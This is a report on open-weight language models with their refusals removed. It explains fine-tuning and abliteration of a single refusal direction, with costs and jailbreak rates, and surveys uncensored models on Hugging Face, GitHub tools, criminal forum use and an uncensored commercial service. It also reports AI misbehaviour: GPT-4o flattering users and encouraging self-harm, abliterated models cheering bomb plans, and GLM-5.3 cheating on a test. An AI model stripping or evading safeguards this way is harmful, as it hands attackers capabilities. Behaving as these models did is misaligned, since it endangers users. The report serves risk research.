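# Safety risks of open-weight language models with their refusals removed

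## What an uncensored open-weight model is

An uncensored open-weight model is a publicly downloadable language model that someone has altered so that it rarely or never refuses a request. A company such as Meta, Alibaba or Zhipu AI trains a chat model to decline requests for things like malware or weapons instructions, then publishes its weights. Somebody else changes the weights so that the model stops refusing, and often uploads the result. Thousands of these altered copies circulate, mostly on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The safety concern is that a person can run one on a private computer and get help that a commercial chat service would decline to give, without any company seeing the request.

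### Weights and what publishing them permits

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and predicts the text that should follow. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine the prediction. Training sets those numbers by running enormous amounts of text through the formula and correcting the weights a little after each wrong prediction. Everything the model has learned, from chemistry to polite phrasing, is in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

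The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download instead of keeping them on its own machines and selling access. Many people call such models "open-source", but their source code may stay private, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered models on Hugging Face, points out. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model in private, study its internals, adapt it and share copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists wider research and less concentrated power among the benefits. It gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best of its time.

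A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It can't do this for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues found people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can take down the official page or publish a corrected version, but the copies already on other people's machines keep working, and their owners can keep sharing them.

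Some buyers want a model that its developer can't withdraw. In mid-2026 Anthropic disabled access to its closed models Mythos and Fable after the Trump administration ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them. In *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, Thorbecke called the episode a free advertisement for Chinese open models, which a customer with enough hardware can run locally without fear of losing them.

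A developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights, just as it cannot recall them. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also add filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish such filters alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off. For example, Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that these controls included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads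 the model can leave out the screening and monitoring systems.

Trained refusals are not secure either. In July 2026 the US standards institute, NIST (2026), published an assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2. NIST found the model potentially harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust.

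### How developers train refusal and how others remove it

Chat models are trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large, varied collection of documents. The resulting base model is not yet trained to answer questions or refuse them, and it may continue a question with more questions. Casper and colleagues, citing several studies, note that it already has most of the finished model's knowledge.

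The second stage, fine-tuning, is much smaller. The developer trains the base model on examples of instructions followed well, and then on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses people's judgements of the model's answers to train a second model, whose scores are then used to train the first model towards answers people prefer. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. When a request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. After enough such examples, the model develops a general habit of declining similar requests, which this report calls "refusal".

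Refusal training therefore comes after the model has acquired its knowledge in pretraining. Removing the refusals leaves that knowledge intact but adds none, so an uncensored copy cannot provide information about a subject that the pretraining text did not cover.

One way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model further on examples in which it complies, using the developer's own process with the preferences reversed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites one team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that took about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make this harder.

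The other method is abliteration, which removes refusal by editing the model's weights directly, without retraining. The name combines "ablation" and "obliteration". The technique came from a discovery about where refusal is located inside a model.

### The single-direction finding

While a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions and have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. Pushing the state along the direction for a topic makes the model write more about that topic.

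Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction of this kind for refusal in all 13 open chat models they studied, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from the models' internal state, refusals fell sharply on a set of 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always declined. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results are evidence that refusal depends on the direction and that the direction is enough to produce it.

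The same erasure can be written permanently into the weights. This is cheap because refusal depends largely on one direction, so a small edit removes most of it. If refusal were spread through the whole network and entangled with everything else, removing it would wreck the model. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5 of computing, and their method needs no harmful answers to train on. Scores hardly changed on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, except on a test of truthfulness.

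The result was less uniform than the title suggests. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 78%. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 4% with Meta's default standing instructions and 63% without them. Those instructions contain explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that their wording did not explain the whole gap. The paper presents its finding as an existence proof and makes no claim about larger or future models. It also leaves open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

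Later work has found that refusal is more complex. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025. One found families of directions that can each govern refusal. The other separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, so a model may still register a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The categories had distinct directions but a shared core, and some components of refusal remained after an erasure. These findings correct the theory more than they change the practical position, because a low-compute edit needs only the shared core. The remaining components may explain why some edited models still sometimes decline requests.

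In a September 2026 test, Anthropic's researchers abliterated GLM-5.3, a current frontier model, as part of a wider evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese trade report, the work took about 2,200 GPU hours, cost $4,400, and brought refusals down to about 3%, 2% and 12% on three sets of harmful requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a single figure of 6%, which is close to the average of the three. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that the edited copy could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Zhipu AI, so it has an interest in the result. The $4,400 cost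 is several hundred times the 2024 figure but still small for any organisation.

### Jailbroken models, base models and weak refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Unlike removing refusals from the weights, it leaves the model unchanged, so the refusals return in the next conversation. A good jailbreak takes some skill to write, and the provider of a closed model can block it once it becomes known. An uncensored copy needs no special prompt, and nobody can patch it from outside. However, the two often have similar effects. In Anthropic's tests, a deceptive prompt got the unaltered GLM-5.3 to take part in harmful work 64% of the time. A second technique that also left the weights unchanged reached 92%, and the abliterated copy reached 100%. ITmedia cautions that these figures come from different test conditions.

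A base model has no refusals to remove, but it is awkward to use because it continues text instead of following instructions. A person who wants step-by-step help has to prompt it carefully. An uncensored chat model keeps the instruction-following it learned in fine-tuning but not the refusals, so it is far easier for a novice to use.

Some models already have weak refusals when they are released. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The evaluation company Irregular ran the official release of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated network attacks. The model refused none and completed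 three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Yet Tom's Hardware reports that the same official release refuses about as often as Anthropic's own models in Anthropic's refusal tests. Both results can be true if the refusal training covered short, blunt requests like those in standard test sets but not long technical assignments. Abliteration would then make very little difference on those assignments, because the original model already does them. Testing an uncensored copy reveals little about the effect of the editing unless someone has run the original model on the same tasks.

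### Compression and who can run these models

A model's size determines what kind of computer it needs. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, several times the memory of any graphics card sold for home use. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 35 gigabytes, and a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 7, which an ordinary gaming computer can hold.

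*Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes compressing models to as little as 1.58 bits per weight, which leaves each weight only three possible values. Rounding can reduce accuracy, but according to the study, compressed models remain good enough for most practical purposes. Some file formats also let models use a computer's main memory when graphics memory is scarce, though they then run more slowly. Small models now run on laptops and even phones.

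The largest models are still impractical to run at home. Tom's Hardware notes that an abliterated GLM-5.3 would need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed, so its likely users are people who own or rent servers. Home users will usually have a smaller or compressed model, and tests of the full-size version can overstate what that model can do.

### Four questions about risk

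Removing refusals directly affects whether a model will answer harmful requests, but does not by itself determine how dangerous the model is. Researchers measure the model's willingness to answer with the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing. Some count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot show whether the remaining responses are harmful or even coherent.

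A model's willingness to answer is separate from its accuracy, which depends on what it learned in pretraining, its size, compression and any damage from the editing. A model that never refuses will also answer when it knows nothing about the subject. Even correct answers need to be interpreted carefully. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, so the score may overstate what the model could do with unfamiliar software.

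What a model can reach or operate depends mostly on the software around it. In a plain chat window, GLM-5.3 would only be able to produce text for a person to act on. In Irregular's simulated networks, the model could issue commands with the same weights, and it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted data.

The hardest thing to measure is how much the model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine, a textbook, existing hacking tools or an unaltered model. Arditi and colleagues thought their technique "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models", because fine-tuning could already strip refusals, and they considered the misuse risk of 2024 models relatively low, though likely to grow. Two years later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking capability available to malicious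 actors, while also helping defenders. Neither judgement rests on a trial comparing people working with and without such a model.

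## Surveys of uncensored models and the applications built on them

Researchers estimate the number of uncensored models mainly by counting repositories on Hugging Face. A repository is a page that holds a model's files, usually with a description and a download counter. Recent counts vary from about 5,000 to more than 12,000, largely because the researchers counted different things.

### The 10a Labs survey

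The most detailed count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which the AI security company published in September 2026. It covers repositories that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to label such models, including Chinese and Japanese ones. They also collected everything from 15 accounts already known for publishing many of them. This gave 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted into classes. GPT-5 rejected 30% of them as irrelevant. The other 12,360 repositories were:

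- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies, which repackage an existing uncensored model so that it runs on ordinary computers
- 547 merges, which blend the weights of an uncensored model with those of another model
- 178 training datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious

Two-thirds of the repositories are therefore copies, so using 12,360 as the number of uncensored models counts many of them several times. The 3,471 repositories may also include duplicates, since two of them may hold the same weights.

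The survey's main weakness is that nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. 10a Labs did not measure how many of the 12,360 repositories were included by mistake, or how many uncensored models GPT-5 wrongly rejected. The search also left out private repositories and other download sites, including Chinese ones.

Small models are the most common. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a Drexel University survey from October 2025, also found that the most common size was about 8 billion parameters. A typical uncensored model is therefore far smaller than the GLM-5.3 copy that Anthropic edited and tested.

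About 57% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey derive from Western models, mainly Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks people edit Qwen because it is widely used, and sees no general preference for Chinese models.

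### Copies and the limits of removal

The people who make uncensored models and the people who publish compressed copies of them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts published original uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published copies.

Copying is much more concentrated among a few accounts than editing is. Three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies, and one of them takes requests from the public. 10a Labs saw no sign that the copiers coordinate with the editors. The copiers take models from public pages and repackage them, partly with automated systems. Each original uncensored model has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one editor's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies by other accounts, or more than nine per model.

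If Hugging Face deletes the account that first published an edited model, compressed copies of the model stay up under other accounts. Each copy is a complete model and runs without the original. Some copies are on a separate download service that Hugging Face does not control.

After 10a Labs collected its survey data, one of the three largest accounts republishing other people's uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published. According to 10a Labs, further copies of these persist elsewhere, but its data end before the removal, so they can't be used to determine how many survived. The account's disappearance did not remove the versions on the other people's own pages.

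The concentration also gives Hugging Face a possible way to limit the supply. 10a Labs argues that acting against a few large copying accounts would affect more of the supply than acting against the same number of editors. This follows from the figures, but the survey provides no evidence on whether other people would then take over the copying.

### Automation and the rise in output

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before a free program for automating abliteration came out in late 2025. In the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. Abliterating a model had previously required understanding its internal workings and writing some code. The program removed most of that work, and 10a Labs considers it the main cause of the rise.

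The survey contains no models made with the program from October 2025 and 132 from November, when they made up 55.5% of original models. Their share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026. The number of accounts that had published at least one original model rose from about 640 to 1,055. Of the people who used the program, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

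The program may not account for the whole rise. If it produced 54% of the 338 models a month, about 155 came from other or unidentified methods, still well above the earlier total of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with the program, because about 21% of the originals had no information on the method and another 17% mentioned abliteration without identifying a tool.

New open-weight releases may also have contributed, since *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that earlier jumps in output tended to coincide with such releases. The study's data end in September 2025, and it reported that growth had recently slowed. Within three months of that date, the new program was out and output was rising quickly.

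### Applications on GitHub

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on uncensored models. From 44,705 candidates, it kept 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, have one as the default setting, or merely recommend one in their instructions.

The survey classes 411 of these applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category covers software designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, and software for content that specifically exploits the lack of refusals. The other 1,232 applications, or 75%, are ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. 10a Labs says the developers of these applications deliberately chose models without safeguards.

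The classification had no class for harmless applications, so a program that uses an uncensored model to summarise court records would count as ambiguous at best. The malicious class may also be too broad, since security firms use hacking software to test their clients' networks. As with the models, nobody checked the results by hand. The 25% is therefore one classifier's estimate of what the software is for, and does not measure how people have used it.

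General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Ninety-two applications were for sexual role-play or stories. Only nine were dedicated malware generators, so most of the 411 malicious applications must have other purposes.

Some of this software is on GitHub, which allows it. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' May 2026 reprint of the story. It permits source code that could help develop malware because it considers such code useful for education and security work.

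Most of the applications have little visible following. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. One group of 109 applications, all using models by the same editor, has 4,264 of those stars, and the rest average about five each. Stars are a poor measure of use, partly because criminals have good reason not to leave them. Some applications also reach people who never visit GitHub. For example, 110 mention Telegram, a messaging service where people with no technical skill can use an uncensored model as a chatbot.

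The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the abliteration program came out, so the many newly edited models cannot have started the acceleration. 10a Labs links it instead to a download service that makes models very easy to install. About 43% of the applications mention this service in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, which the service offers by default, appears in 30% of the applications.

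This evidence rests only on timing, and the general growth of AI programming could have had the same effect. Still, it suggests that developers choose from a few convenient models, and that thousands of additional uploads make little difference to them.

Companies also supply uncensored models. One commercial AI service commissioned one from a well-known model editor and sells access to it. Other people then published 73 repackaged versions of the model on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub repositories use either the model or the company's paid service.

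### Concentration of downloads

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* includes download totals, which the 10a Labs survey does not. It found 8,608 repositories of altered models from 1,303 accounts, up to 9 September 2025. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads for them, with no figure for 837 of the repositories. One official Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The altered models made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

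The top five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads, the top ten served 76.8%, and the top 20 served 85.8%. The study's abstract gives the 60% figure for the top 5% of accounts instead of the top five. This must be an error, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone served almost 86%. 10a Labs repeats the error and also applies the figure to the number of models instead of downloads.

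The two surveys differ on how much compressed copies matter. 10a Labs regards compression and copying as the step that makes a model usable in practice. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that compressed models make up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, and concludes that people mostly download full-size models.

The Drexel study's 10.1% figure is doubtful because the same study attributes 21.5% of all downloads to one account, which the 10a Labs survey lists as the largest publisher of compressed copies. The Drexel study inferred compression from labels without inspecting the files and counted unlabelled models as full-size, so it may have misclassified many compressed copies.

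### Why the counts differ

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models as abliterated in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News. The report also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security and based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. NCITE found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those whose makers removed refusals by other methods.

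NCITE (2026) itself gave a lower figure of more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023, in an account of its September demonstration to members of Congress. The two figures are compatible, since both are minimums and NCITE may have used an older count. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, reported over 4,800 models with the "abliterated" tag in March, and more than 3.5 million downloads. Orr works for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services.

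The developer of the abliteration program told the Financial Times in May that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads, The Irish Times reported. No survey confirms either number. The rate in the 10a Labs survey implies that only about 1,500 original uncensored models, made by any method, appeared between the program's release and early March. The developer's model count could be right only if growth was very fast after that or if it includes compressed copies. The 13 million downloads are also almost four times Orr's total for all abliterated models two months earlier.

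Keyword searches miss models whose names and descriptions give no hint that they are uncensored. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin and colleagues instead traced which models people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others, and what training data they had used. According to 10a Labs, they found 11,000 uncensored models.

| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number | Downloads |
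|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | to September 2025 | repositories matching a broad list of terms | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | models found through their relations to others | 11,000 | not given |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 | not given |
| Orr | March 2026 | models with the "abliterated" tag | over 4,800 | over 3.5 million |
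| Program's author, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | models made with his program | over 3,500 (his claim) | 13 million (his claim) |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 | not given |
| NCITE | September 2026 | abliterated models | more than 5,000 | not given |

Surveys count different numbers of uncensored models partly because they use different search terms. A search for "abliterated" misses models uncensored by fine-tuning. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included the terms "roleplay" and "unlock", which can also bring in interactive fiction models whose makers did not alter the refusals.

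Copies explain another part of the difference, since the 10a Labs total falls from 12,360 to 3,471 when copies, merges and datasets are excluded. The two surveys also cover different periods. The Drexel data include many models from 2023, which 10a Labs left out, but end before the new program came into use.

Download totals can also differ because Hugging Face has two download figures. The standard figure covers only the last 30 days, and the all-time total is separate, according to a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. Adding up the standard figures therefore gives a much lower total than adding up the all-time ones. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reported that the all-time figure sometimes fell from one day to the next.

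### Downloads, users and misuse

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in a repository as a download, including requests for information about a file that don't transfer it. Someone who copies a whole repository of compressed files adds one download for each file, although most people take only one. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the site does not adjust the totals for repeat downloads by the same user. Organisations on one of its paid plans can buy anonymised logs that help them estimate the number of separate downloaders, but only for their own models.

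The number of users could be much lower than the number of downloads, because one person may download the same model again for a new computer, and a rented server may download it each time it starts. For some models it could be higher, because a single downloaded copy can serve thousands of people through a website or chatbot, and people can also share copies directly or get them from other sites. Nobody has a reliable way to convert 43.1 million downloads into a number of people.

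The surveys contain even less information about misuse. WXXI News reports that people also use these models for purposes such as security research and simulating attacks for the police. The prompts stay private, so the download statistics don't show whether a model went to someone planning a crime or to a novelist.

The label "uncensored" is a claim by the person who uploaded the model, and the 10a Labs survey did not test whether the models it covered still refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of the altered models it found, which answered 80% of harmful requests on average, so some models counted in these surveys still refuse a fair share of harmful requests.

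## Reports of criminal and lawful use

Finding out what people do with uncensored models is harder than counting them. Most of the evidence comes from websites, adverts and forum posts that mention the models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (August 2025) examined this material in the most detail and linked uncensored models to 52 websites, 229 programs on GitHub and 32 posts on criminal forums.

### How the study identified uncensored models

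Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in mid-2024, and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so the researchers could not test them all. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 datasets that people had used to train them. They then mapped which models and datasets came from which others. A model made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful answers was probably uncensored too, even if its description didn't mention refusals.

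The researchers trained a classifier on 1,218 models labelled uncensored and 1,218 described as safety-trained. It classed 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored. On labelled models not used in training, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. The labels came from tags and descriptions, which can be wrong.

The researchers also put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 models classed as uncensored and 22 classed as safe. Based on a search for refusal phrases, the uncensored models answered 69% of the questions on average and the safe ones 23%. The researchers took this as confirmation that all 84 were uncensored, but the average shows that some of them still refused many questions.

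*Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts any model without adequate safeguards as uncensored, even if its developer never trained it to refuse. Only 548 of its 11,598 models were made by abliteration. The most downloaded model in the study, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official base model from the French company Mistral. The 11,598 models average 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular account for 85 million of these, and at least seven of the ten are developers' own releases. Including developers' own releases probably explains much of the gap between this total and the 43.1 million downloads in the Drexel survey.

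### Websites and programs

The researchers next looked for websites that advertised uncensored AI and tried to identify the models behind them. They succeeded for 65 sites, of which 52 used at least one model that the study classed as uncensored. They identified the models on 30 of the 52 by monitoring network traffic. For the others, they relied on the sites' settings pages and users' discussions, which are weaker evidence because users can be mistaken. Of the 52 sites, 37 also offered closed models or models with safeguards, so a conversation on one of them may not have involved an uncensored model.

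Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52 sites. Fifteen sites offered general uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual stories, with some sites offering more than one service. The study counts everything except general chat as cybercrime, although sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. Only the ten hacking sites fit the usual meaning of cybercrime, and some of their customers may be security testers. Licences did little to restrain these businesses, since 25 of the 52 sites used models whose licences forbid commercial use.

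The most serious example was a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. Journalists had reported that it contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and began to remove them, but some users reworded theirs to avoid the ban. The researchers learned from users' discussions that the company was running two publicly available uncensored models under new names. The users of at least 183 accounts said they had paid for subscriptions costing $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The more expensive subscriptions also included closed models such as GPT-4o, so even here the uncensored models were only part of the service.

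Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of the 229 programs on GitHub. They judged most benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories. The 10a Labs survey, which used an automated classifier, put the malicious share at 25%.

One of the GitHub programs imitates Adolf Hitler. Its maker took a very small base model, which had no refusals to remove, and trained it further on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The program answered nearly all of 192 racist or Hitler-related prompts, while two ordinary chat models refused more than 90% of them.

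### Criminal forums and extremist claims

The study also searched three criminal forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant posts. Twenty of them promoted applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. WormGPT's seller claimed that it ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model. If so, WormGPT used a base model that had not been trained to refuse. Other reports linked GPT-J to a similar product called EscapeGPT, but it was advertised as a "jailbreak GPT", which suggests that it may have relied on prompts instead. An earlier study of 212 malicious AI services, also led by Lin, found both methods in use. The existence of a criminal chatbot therefore does not by itself show that anyone has removed a model's refusals.

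In the other 12 posts, experienced users explained how to build a private chatbot instead of paying for a criminal one. One user shared code for a program that would write malware on request, along with a list of suitable models. Most of the models had "uncensored" in their names, so this is a fairly clear case of someone recommending altered models for crime. The post does not show that anyone followed the instructions or that the resulting malware worked.

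WXXI News reports a similar exchange from research by Alice. A cybercrime forum user wanted to bypass a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended the free abliteration program. In a separate case brought to light by the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for attacking a building in the United States. The claim does not establish which model the person used, whether anyone had altered it, or whether its answers were correct.

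Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the encouragement abliterated models give than about the information they provide. He told reporters that some respond enthusiastically to bomb plans, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. He based this on watching the models respond, and did not describe anyone they had influenced in this way.

### Why there are few documented cases

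A provider can search its logs for misuse of a closed model and publish what it finds, but it has no logs for a model run on a private computer. Outsiders usually learn about the use of such a model only if the user talks about it or investigators examine the computer. They can also rarely tell from a phishing email or a piece of malware which model wrote it.

The known cases therefore over-represent people who boast or advertise, and a cautious criminal who works alone would not appear in any of these sources. They also over-represent closed models, whose providers look for misuse. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards, but there is no way to tell whether people use uncensored models for this more or less often.

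Reports can also overstate misuse. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate what their chatbots can do, and an extremist's boast may be false. The small number of documented cases and the existence of thousands of models are equally weak evidence of how common misuse is.

### A commercial service without refusals

A company that runs an uncensored model for its customers could keep logs and check who those customers are. One such company, a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025, takes its name from abliteration. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that the company released a version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026 with the refusals edited out of the weights.

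Customers can use the model through a web browser or connect it to their own software, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. They therefore don't need the hardware, which most people lack, to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. For hacking, this easy access may matter more than the removal of refusals, given how willing the official GLM-5.3 was to help in Irregular's tests.

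The company says the model is for offensive hacking, red-teaming (simulating attacks to find weaknesses) and testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. A co-founder, identified only as Devon, argued that defenders need to reproduce attackers' behaviour and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Gizmodo thinks the company is also aiming at developers who are tired of unnecessary refusals. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it declined harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

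A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that the service's models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot produce images or video. Customers can add their own restrictions through an optional moderation system, and the company is working on ways to prevent violence. However, SC Media reports that it has not introduced robust identity checks. Without them, the company has little means of knowing whether its customers are defenders, as its justification for the service requires.

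The service has drawn criticism. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market of companies selling versions of leading models without their safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities because of a lack of regulation. Gizmodo accepts that excessive refusals are a problem but calls abandoning safeguards altogether a reckless solution.

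According to SC Media, some security companies find uncensored models valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for their own work. If fine-tuning is enough, a security company can meet its needs privately, without anyone selling an uncensored model to the public.

### Security testers, writers and other lawful users

Security testers have a strong reason to want fewer refusals. Their clients pay them to attack a network before criminals do, and the work involves the same questions and code as a real attack. A request to a model often doesn't show whether the network's owner has agreed to the test.

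Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, describe this problem from experience. They work for Cracken AI, which uses AI agents for authorised hacking, and they report that an uncensored model lets an agent do much more without human help. They tried to remove only the refusals that concern hacking, and had their best result with Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. On their own set of requests, refusals changed as follows:

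| Type of request | Refused by the original model | Refused by the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 100% | 7% |
| Privacy violations | 100% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 100% | 56% |
| Violence | 100% | 75% |
| Misinformation | 100% | 88% |
| Explicit content | 100% | 100% |

The effect was weaker on a set of requests from public tests, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. Of the 24 models studied, some barely changed and others lost their refusals in every category. The Kimi K2 result suggests that a security tester does not always need a model that will help with everything. But a criminal hacker would find the same edited model just as useful, so this does not solve the problem of misuse.

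Most uncensored models are probably made for purposes other than security work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts 3,446 models for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual stories, but only 413 whose makers mentioned offensive hacking. These figures suggest that many users want fiction that ordinary models decline to write. Another 390 models were for medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which, according to the study, ordinary models are more likely to refuse requests. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, states that people make abliterated models mainly to help with simulated attacks. The study's figures cover all kinds of uncensored models and end in July 2025, so they may not describe the abliterated models that appeared later.

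Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the free abliteration program, told WXXI News that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that some criminal use is unavoidable with any tool. He objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask, and fears that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. His argument about who should control the technology does not require the harm to be small, but his comparison with search engines depends on how much more a model provides than a search does.

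### Refusals of military questions

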